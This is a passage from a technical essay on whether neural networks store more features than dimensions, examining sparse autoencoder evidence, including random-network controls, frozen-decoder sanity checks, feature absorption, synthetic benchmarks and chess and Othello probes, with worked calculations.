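The classifiers provide a simple case of the strong form. A ResNet-50, another image classifier, reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions before its output layer. Each wrong answer produces one missed label and one false label, for a squared error of 2, and the variances of ten equally common labels add to 0.9. The average $R^2$ is therefore $1 - 2(0.055)/0.9$, or about 0.88, with five labels per dimension. The network's own output layer reads the labels from these directions, so the network certainly uses them.

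But class labels are unusually easy to pack because exactly one is active at a time, as in the circle that Gurnee and colleagues imagined. A choice among ten exclusive labels carries much less information than ten independent yes-or-no answers. The researchers also imposed the two-dimensional layer, though some ordinary classifiers have more classes than dimensions without an added bottleneck. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. In both networks, the labelled directions belong to the output layer. Earlier layers have no such labels, so researchers have to estimate feature directions there from the activations.

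## Sparse autoencoders on trained language models

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) estimates feature directions from activations alone. Researchers record millions of activation vectors from one layer and train a separate network to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a long list called the *dictionary*. Each direction has a *latent*, a unit whose value sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. The dictionary can contain far more directions than the layer has dimensions. The largest reported counts of features in language models come from SAEs.

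### Encoder, dictionary and loss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a standard form. For an activation vector $h$ and a dictionary with $D$ latents, the SAE computes

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i\, d_i$$

The vectors $e_i$ and numbers $b_i$ make up the encoder, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $c$ is a constant offset. Training minimises the average of

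$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero on any given input. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could make the penalty negligible by making $z_i$ tiny and $d_i$ huge. Instead of using this penalty, many newer SAEs keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input (TopK) or the largest across a batch of inputs (BatchTopK).

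In a two-dimensional example, a sparse autoencoder has three latents with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its encoder projects the activation onto each direction and keeps only the largest result. For $h = (1.2, 1.6)$, the projections are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so only the third latent is active, and $2.0\, d_3$ rebuilds $h$ exactly. The first two latents could also rebuild it, with values 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty would then be $2.8\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$.

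The SAE gets this benefit whether $d_3$ is a separate feature or just a frequent combination of the other two. This is the earlier problem of counting $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ as three features, except that here the training objective rewards including the third.

### From dictionaries to superposition

The usual argument from SAEs to the strong form has four premises:

1. The dictionary has many more active latents than the layer has dimensions.
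2. A typical latent responds to something that people can describe, so it stands for a property of the input.
3. Changing a latent's value changes the network's output in a way that fits the description, so the network uses the property.
4. Different latents stand for different features.

If all four premises hold, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and their directions must overlap. The fourth premise often goes unstated, although the three-direction example shows how it can fail.

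The second premise needs evidence that a latent tracks a property that can be measured without the SAE. The definition of superposition requires a readout that recovers feature values. An SAE can always read its own latents perfectly, because a latent's value is a function of the activation, but this doesn't show that the latents correspond to features.

### Twelve million latents

Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found latents specific to Arabic script and to DNA sequences, but it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions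 explained at least 65% of the variance.

One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Others respond to sarcasm or to errors in code, and amplifying a latent could steer the model's output towards that latent's theme. The team acknowledged that it had no rigorous way to check whether the latents capture the model's computations.

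About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's width, but residual streams usually have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions, so the first premise surely holds.

Twelve million is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Templeton and colleagues found that the number of latents that minimises the loss grows roughly as a power of the compute available for training the SAE, so a larger budget would have justified a wider dictionary. Shi and colleagues likewise treat dictionary width as a setting distinct from the number of features.

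A wider dictionary can keep improving even when there are no separate features to find. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle in the plane, and the SAE may use one latent at a time. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the unexplained share of the squared length is

$$\frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

This is about 12% for five latents, 3% for ten and 0.8% for twenty. All twenty latents are live, and each responds to a narrow, easily described range of angles, even though the layer stores a single angle in two dimensions.

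### SAEs on random transformers

If interpretable latents reveal what a network has learned, they should be scarce in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared the trained models with untrained ones, and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token's input vector, so no token had a consistent representation.

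A language model described each latent from the text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. But random versions of the smallest models scored lower than trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

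Latents in the random models tend to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens and found that the spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched a clear description. The average interpretability score does not reflect this effect of training.

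The random networks do have superposition in one sense. As in the output layer, there are far more tokens than dimensions, and the current token is easy to recover. Heap and colleagues note that multiplying by a matrix preserves this kind of code, because if $h = Wf$, then $Ah = (AW)f$, which is a sum of the same features along new directions. The vocabulary alone can therefore produce more readable features than dimensions, without any learning.

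They also passed structureless Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could reconstruct its outputs almost as sparsely as the outputs for inputs that did contain superposed features. A good sparse reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that the inputs contained superposed features.

The problem may be worse for language than for other data, because rare words already correspond to rare concepts. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues' work on chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

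### Directions frozen near random values

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted the SAE. The model was Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE dictionaries had 73,728 latents. In their main comparison, restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing.

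These scores come from different restricted SAEs, and no single one matches a fully trained SAE on every test. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12, with about 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | What training could change | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
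| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and each direction by up to 37 degrees | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | The directions and the activation thresholds | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The gap is widest in reconstruction. The fully trained SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for the soft-frozen decoder and 43% for the frozen one. Full training was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, but it was significantly better at single-latent probing in only 21 and at causal editing in only 20.

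Sparse probing, applied here to latents instead of neurons, depends on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn useful detectors, so a good probing score is expected. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it still scored 0.638 (chance is 0.5), probably because some of 73,728 random detectors will fit almost any concept. The frozen decoder's directions also weren't fully random, since Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the covariance of real activations.

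The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, this leaves a component of length 0.6 that can point anywhere perpendicular to the start. Training can therefore give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match may be enough for these tests.

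They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which shrinks the free component to about 0.31. Causal editing fell only to 0.681 and single-latent probing to 0.637. The test results therefore depend little on the exact directions, though even this version can learn much more than a random one.

In the causal editing test, the researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves every fact alone, including the target. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, barely above that. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so their similarity to the frozen versions there is uninformative.

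The interpretability test has a different weakness: a description can score well on it and still be almost useless for predicting the latent's value in ordinary text. The test checks whether a language model can use the description to separate 50 sequences that activate the latent from 50 that don't. Suppose the model classifies 90% of each group correctly, and the latent is active in one of every thousand sequences of ordinary text. Fewer than 1% of the ordinary sequences that fit the description would then activate the latent. A score of 0.90 therefore falls well short of showing the accurate readout that the definition of superposition requires.

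### Different widths and seeds

If latents were the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find roughly the same ones. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different latents. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a known failure mode of SAEs.

If SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, there may be too many features for one dictionary, so that each SAE finds a different subset. A single dictionary would then underestimate the number of features. Alternatively, many different dictionaries might fit the activations about equally well, with none of them uniquely correct. Pooling the latents from many runs and removing duplicates would help to distinguish these explanations. If the runs sample a fixed set of features, the number of distinct latents should level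 off as more runs are added, which is roughly what Arora and colleagues found for the atoms of word embeddings. Continued growth would suggest that the dictionaries divide up the space arbitrarily, though the set of features might also just be very large.

Changing the dictionary's width raises a similar problem. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before they get their own latent, as one would expect if wider dictionaries find real features that narrower ones miss. But Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can also split one feature into several latents, so the number of latents can grow without the SAE finding any new features. Widening also doesn't always make latents more specific. In Ait Hou and Hwa's work, latents that blend two senses of a word were about as common in the larger dictionary as in the smaller one.

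### A count that ignores rare latents

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, replace the number of latents with an *effective* number of features. Let $p_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total activation over a dataset. Then

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. They interpret $\psi > 1$ as superposition. Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$, but shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give only about 2.6, so rarely active latents add little.

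The measure is more stable than a raw count, but it still depends on the SAE. In a small network trained on parity tasks, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was moderate. With a weak penalty, $F$ kept growing, and with a very strong one, the features disappeared. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings. Their absolute figures also need care, because they give both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for the same MLP layer of Pythia-70M. They describe the higher figure as twenty times the number of neurons, which implies about 500 neurons. That matches the 512 dimensions of the layer's output, not its 2,048 neurons.

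They describe $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, but $F$ can be smaller than the number of perpendicular directions the features need. Two features with shares of 0.99 and 0.01, for example, have $F \approx 1.06$ but need two perpendicular directions to avoid interference. A layer could therefore pack many rare features into too few dimensions and still have $\psi < 1$. Conversely, an SAE that splits features can push $\psi$ above 1 without superposition.

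Comparisons between networks are more useful. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced $F$ by up to half. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) had shown that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons so that it survives when one is switched off. If both results hold for the same networks, neurons became more polysemantic while the number of features fell, so using polysemanticity to measure superposition would have given the wrong direction of change.

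### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs don't fully reconstruct the activations. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues include this remainder, known as *dark matter*, among the documented failures of SAEs. It may not consist of rare features that a wider dictionary would find.

Adding latents to an SAE can't remove all of its reconstruction error. Suppose a single feature is active with strength $a$, and the SAE has exactly the right direction for it, with length 1. The best latent value minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. The sparsity penalty $\lambda z$ therefore shrinks the latent value and leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$, however many other latents the dictionary has. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage, but if more than $k$ separate features are active at once, they have to leave some out.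 The error may also contain structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) studied a transformer that forecasts electricity use. For the shortest forecasts, making the dictionary eight times as wide reduced the reconstruction error by only about 10%, from 0.0449 to 0.0402. The unexplained remainder therefore does not represent undiscovered features that can be added to the count. It is not evidence against superposition either, since the shrinkage error occurs even when the dictionary is perfect.

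### Cells and forecasts

Two studies of non-language models used dictionaries of the same size relative to the model's dimensions and reached opposite conclusions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each of its 18 layers has 1,152 dimensions, and each dictionary has 4,608 latents. Of the 82,525 live latents, only 189 had a cosine above 0.7 with any of their layer's 50 leading singular vectors, the perpendicular directions that capture most of the activations' variation. Kendiukhov concludes that 99.8% of the features are invisible to standard linear methods, and that the model represents more than 70 concepts per dimension.

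The figure of 70 is the total number of latents across 18 layers divided by the width of a single layer. Within each layer the ratio is four, which Kendiukhov set by choosing the width of the autoencoders.

The comparison with singular vectors would also count most features as invisible if there were no superposition. The squared cosines between one singular vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most two of those directions can have a cosine above 0.7 with it. If Geneformer had exactly 1,152 perpendicular features, at most 100 could match the 50 singular vectors, and at least 91% would count as invisible. Random directions would almost never match a singular vector, so nearly all of them would count as invisible too.

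About half of the latents match known biological categories. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated latents one at a time, this typically disrupted genes in the latent's category 2.4 times as much as other genes. This supports the third premise for those latents, but they are far fewer than the 1,152 dimensions.

Yıldırım's models have a single layer with 32 to 256 neurons in its MLP block. Yıldırım replaced the neurons' activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Dictionaries with half as many latents as neurons and dictionaries with four times as many differed by only 0.214% on average. On one benchmark with 32 neurons, a dictionary of 16 latents kept the forecasting error within 0.3% of the original. The forecasts on that benchmark can be computed from 16 numbers, so the task doesn't seem to require more features than neurons. Yıldırım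 rightly claims only that superposition is unnecessary for these forecasts, since the layer might still contain features that don't affect them.

At least 93% of the latents in Yıldırım's widest dictionaries were live on seven of the eight benchmarks. Kendiukhov's counting method would therefore give these small forecasting models nearly four features per neuron. Yıldırım reached the opposite conclusion by checking whether the extra latents affected the output. Running the same check on a language model, with dictionaries narrower and wider than the layer, would test the strong form better than counting live latents.

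### Do the controls affect the hypothesis?

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs can find learned features. A defender of superposition could go further and argue that the controls discredit only a measuring tool. This is right for the interpretability scores. If random networks and heavily restricted dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones, the scores provide little evidence that a model has learned more features than it has dimensions, and they can't count against that hypothesis either.

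But this reply weakens the second premise, because interpretability scores were its main support. Without that premise, the millions of live latents mostly reflect the chosen dictionary width. The case for the strong form in the middle layers of language models then has to rely more on toy models and on the plausible idea that language involves more properties than a layer has dimensions.

Two findings still point to learned structure after the controls. Fully trained SAEs consistently reconstruct activations better than frozen ones, and trained models have well-described latents that aren't tied to a few tokens. Neither finding shows that features outnumber dimensions. Learned directions would also reconstruct activations better than random ones in a layer with 2,304 dimensions and only 2,000 features, all perpendicular. Heap and colleagues scored only 100 latents per SAE, so they can't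 tell whether the more abstract latents outnumber the dimensions.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) offers a test that doesn't rely on descriptions. Suppose two networks have the same $n$ features but compress them into $m$ dimensions along independent random directions. Standard measures of similarity between their activations are then roughly $m/(m+n)$. With 1,000 features in 250 dimensions, this is only 0.2, even though the features are identical. If SAEs recover the features, comparing latents should give a higher similarity, and it did in pretrained vision and language models. Rotation can't explain the low similarity of the raw activations, because these measures ignore rotations.

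This prediction could have failed, which makes it more valuable than another interpretability score. It still needs the random-network control, because two random transformers given the same text would both have latents for single tokens, and those latents might match just as well.

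## Sparse autoencoders tested where the features are known

Researchers can test an SAE against known features by choosing the feature directions themselves, as in the toy models. They add up the active directions to produce activation vectors, train an SAE on the vectors alone, and compare the directions it learns with the ones they chose. Board games offer a compromise, since the network learns the game by itself but people can write down in advance what it ought to represent.

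### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions as their features. Each feature was active with probability 0.00625, independently of the others, so about 20 were active at once. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and set its sparsity so that about 20 latents would be active at once. Researchers who train SAEs on language models don't know how many features there are or how many are active at once.

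The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents. JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, also found almost none of the features. The TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contain enough information to identify the feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter constraint leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

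An SAE can explain this much variance with the wrong directions because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. Even among 3,200 random directions, the nearest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Suppose we repeatedly pick the random direction closest to whatever part of the activation remains. The first pick removes about 12% of the squared length. If each later pick removed the same share of what was left, 20 picks would explain more than 90%, even though none of the directions is a true feature. SAE encoders don't search this carefully, but the calculation suggests that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

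In a second test, the features' probabilities ranged from about three in a million to 6%. Each of the four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained version.

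These tests are harsh in how many features they activate at once. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, projecting onto one feature's direction picks up interference about half as strong as the feature itself. As Shi and colleagues note, even a sparse solver needs a number of dimensions proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. Here $20\ln(3200/20)$ is about 101, compared with the 100 dimensions available, so reading the values accurately may be close to impossible. Language models may well be less crowded. In any case, the overlapping features are there by construction, so an SAE's failure to find them is not evidence against the feature-level claim.

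### When theory guarantees recovery

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when the best possible SAE must return the true features. They consider activations $h = Wf$ and an SAE with no biases, no sparsity penalty and one shared matrix $V$:

$$\hat h = V^\top \sigma(Vh)$$

where $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a TopK rule. Suppose that no two feature directions have a positive inner product and that the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. As the features become extremely rare, $V = W^\top$ minimises the loss, apart from the order of the latents and any unused ones, and the latents then equal the feature values exactly. In this limit almost every nonempty input has a single active feature, so there is no interference.

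Sparse autoencoders can find the feature directions even when the features aren't extremely rare. In Korznikov and colleagues' first test, almost no inputs had just one active feature, yet the TopK autoencoder found nearly every direction.

When several features are active, the latent values can be badly wrong even if the directions are right. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, an antipodal pair of features has values 1.0 and 0.8. These cancel to 0.2 on their shared axis, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this *feature shrinking* and count it as a limitation of SAEs. But feature values of 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so no readout could tell the two cases apart. The example fails the second clause of the definition of superposition, readability.

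They also state that the solution is unique in the sparse limit when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. This can't be true of every ReLU SAE of this form. Let four features point along the positive and negative halves of two axes in the plane, and rotate all four latent directions by 45 degrees. A feature of strength $t$ then activates two latents at $t/\sqrt2$ each, which reconstruct the activation exactly. Reconstruction error therefore can't distinguish this dictionary from the true one. A TopK rule with $k=1$ can, and so can a sparsity penalty, because the sum of the latent values rises from $t$ to $\sqrt2\,t$. The preference for the true directions comes from sparsity, so training can favor a different dictionary whenever it is sparser than the true one.

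### Absorption

Such a dictionary exists whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors representing "mentions an animal" and "mentions a dog". Every text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, so if both features have strength 1, the only possible nonzero activations are $u_1$ and $u_1 + u_2$.

A dictionary with the true directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ needs both latents for a dog text, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. Now keep the first direction but change the second:

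$$d_1 = u_1, \qquad d_2 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The encoder vectors $e_1 = u_1 - u_2$ and $e_2 = \sqrt2\,u_2$, with no biases, give latent values of $(1, 0)$ for other animals and $(0, \sqrt2)$ for dogs. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the penalty for a dog text falls by 29%, to $\sqrt2\,\lambda$.

An "animal" latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fire for every animal except dogs, because the "dog" latent also encodes "animal". David Chanin and colleagues described this *absorption* in SAEs for language models in 2024. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that Chanin's team could not eliminate it by changing the SAE's size or sparsity.

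The two latents have a cosine of 0.71, although the features are perpendicular. If a parent feature has several mutually exclusive children, each child's latent can absorb the parent's direction, which gives any two of these latents a cosine of 0.5. Overlap between the directions in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the features overlap.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built this kind of hierarchy into a much larger test. Its synthetic data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be active at once. Some features are also correlated, and their frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because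 they assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes with a tuned threshold reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.95 for rare on/off features. The activations therefore hold more than five readable features per dimension, and the SAEs detect them less well than the probes do.

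Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs are the bottleneck, because the linear representation hypothesis holds here by construction. That is fair, but some of the shortfall comes from the dictionary's width, since an SAE with too few latents reduces its reconstruction error by mixing features. They acknowledge this and regard it as part of the problem that SAEs ought to solve.

The rankings also depend on details of the training. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark, TopK came first again. With 20 active latents, its average best cosine similarity with the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three, of which Matryoshka scored lowest.

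Much like the greedy search described above, the Matching Pursuit architecture picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. It had the best reconstructions in the benchmark but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compressed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but matched the features even less well.

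Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the scores that researchers use to evaluate SAEs on real language models. Two of these scores switch off selected latents and measure the effect on linear probes. With the largest number of latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data, one of the two became negatively correlated with true quality when many latents were switched off. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable score, though it separated variants of the same architecture poorly. Automated interpretability can't be validated on synthetic data, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words.

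### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used transformers trained to predict the next move in chess or Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, but earlier studies had shown that linear probes can read the board position from the networks' activations.

The researchers listed the properties that a chess network should represent, one for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 types of piece, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For each property, they found the latent that detects it best, and averaged these latents' F1 scores to get the SAE's *coverage*. For a second score, *board reconstruction*, they took all the latents that detect a property with at least 95% precision, and predicted that the property holds if any of them is active.

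| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In language, SAEs on random transformers earned good interpretability scores from latents that respond to single tokens. That doesn't work here, because no single move reveals whether there is a knight on f3. The knight may have moved on, or the opponent may have captured it. A network has to combine many moves to keep track of the board, and a random network hasn't learned to do so. The gap between 0.11 and 0.48 is therefore good evidence that the latents reflect something the network has learned. (The 0.27 for Othello needn't reflect any knowledge of the board. A latent that is always on scores 0.26 for a property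 that holds 15% of the time.)

The gap isn't evidence of superposition, however, since a trained network would also beat a random one if its features were all perpendicular.

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction in the trained network, as one would expect if SAEs split features. Suppose four latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different quarter of the positions that have one, with no false alarms. The best single latent has an F1 score of only 0.4, even though the four together detect the knight perfectly. A latent for a common arrangement of pieces would behave like this, since it is precise about several squares but misses most of the positions where any given one of those pieces is on its square.

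The probe results bear more directly on the strong form, although Karvonen and colleagues don't discuss them in these terms. The chess network has 512 dimensions, and the list has 768 properties, or 736 without the 32 that would put a pawn on the first or last rank, where pawns can't stand. If the average of 0.98 is typical of those 736, a linear readout with a threshold can recover about 1.4 properties per dimension from a trained transformer.

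This is suggestive but not conclusive. The properties are far from independent, since a square holds at most one piece and pieces often stay where they started. The network might therefore store fewer quantities than there are properties, and applying thresholds to those quantities could recover the rest. The table also has no result for a linear probe on the random network, and Hänni and colleagues showed with random layers that a probe can read properties that a network never learned to store separately.

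### A thousand latents for two features

Splitting can produce a very wide dictionary even when there is no superposition. Suppose a layer has two features with perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. Both are always active, with strengths $a$ and $b$ drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dictionary with the two true directions reconstructs every activation exactly, and its latent values sum to $a + b$, which averages 1.

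Now take 1,000 latents whose directions fan out evenly from $u_1$ to $u_2$. Every activation lies within 0.05 degrees of one of them, so that latent can reconstruct it alone, with an error below a millionth of its squared length. Its value is about $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which averages

$$\frac{\sqrt2 + \ln(1+\sqrt2)}{3} \approx 0.77$$

The sparsity penalty is therefore 23% lower than with the true features. Unless $\lambda$ is tiny or very large, 1,000 latents beat two.

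An ordinary ReLU encoder can't pick out the nearest direction for every combination of strengths, but a TopK encoder with $k=1$ can. With $k=1$, the dictionary of true directions must drop the weaker feature each time and leaves 25% of the squared length unexplained, while the fan of 1,000 directions leaves almost nothing. With $k=2$, the true directions again give perfect reconstruction and the fan has no advantage, but nobody knows the right $k$ for a language model.

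All 1,000 latents are live, and each one is specific. If the features were "legal text" and "formal tone", one latent would respond to legal text in a slightly casual tone and another to very formal text with a little legal content. Changing a latent's value could also change the output in a way that fits its description. The layer stores only two perpendicular features, and the SAE has 500 latents per dimension. The first three premises of the usual argument from SAEs would then hold, but the fourth, that different latents stand for different features, is false.

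How often trained SAEs learn latents for mixtures of features is an empirical question. Two features that are always active together are an extreme case, and an SAE gains little from a latent for a mixture of features that seldom coincide. But in real text, many properties often occur together.

### A matching latent that never fires

An SAE can also find a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. Bal trained the standard toy autoencoder with 32 features and 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of the features. Bal then trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents on the autoencoder's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest cosine, ignoring the sign. With $k=4$, all 22 matches passed the usual threshold of 0.90. In two of them the cosine was above 0.999, yet the latent didn't fire on any of 500 inputs in which only that feature was active.

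Both features belong to antipodal pairs. Each feature's matched latent points along the other member of its pair, so the feature has a negative projection onto the latent, which the encoder's ReLU turns into zero. The latent can still steer the feature, even though it doesn't activate for it. When Bal set one of these latents to a negative value by hand, the feature's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average.

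This is a sound warning about matching by cosine alone, but the audit may underestimate the SAE. In Bal's earlier runs, SAEs of this kind had a reconstruction error of about 0.011. Each feature is active 5% of the time with an average squared strength of 1/3, so two features that no latent reconstructed would together add roughly 0.03 to the error, more than that total. Other latents that the unsigned match missed probably do reconstruct them.

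Bal's abstract makes the more dramatic claim that up to 77% of the features passing the bar in a deliberately poor SAE have latents that never fire. But the 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, whether or not they passed, and only one of those 17 had passed. In a repeat under more controlled conditions, three of the 18 features that passed had latents that never fired. Bal also tried the method on an SAE for GPT-2, using 83 hand-written concepts and a lower bar of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of them had a latent that never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

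### The missing control

None of these studies trained SAEs on features that don't overlap. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width of their space from 256 to 1,536 dimensions, but even the widest had more than ten features per dimension. The random networks in the chess study control for what the network has learned, rather than for overlap.

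Bal trained SAEs only on the network with 32 features and 8 dimensions, although a network without superposition was also available. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, the toy autoencoder gave every feature its own perpendicular direction at every level of sparsity. Up to 82% of the features looked superposed after too little training, but this went away with more training steps.

The control would use perpendicular features, no more numerous than the dimensions, and rotate them randomly so that the neurons become polysemantic. Researchers would then train SAEs on the resulting activations, with the same relative widths and sparsity settings used for language models. If the features are rare and independent, the SAEs may well return little more than the true directions. If the features form hierarchies and often occur in combination, the calculations above suggest that the SAEs could return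 extra latents with overlapping directions. If the extra latents were as numerous and specific as the latents in language models, the number of latents would no longer be evidence for the strong form. If they were mostly dead, the large dictionaries from language models would be harder to explain without superposition.

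## Features that are not single directions

The tests so far have assumed that a feature has one direction and a single number as its value. Some properties don't fit that description well. The days of the week form a cycle, and a temperature can fall anywhere along a range. If language models store such properties as curves, counting directions may be the wrong way to count features.

### Days and months on a circle

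In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts and either the parts are statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of places, or a fraction of the inputs falls in a lower-dimensional slice, as when each breed of dog has its own axis. Since real data are noisy, they replace both conditions with graded scores.

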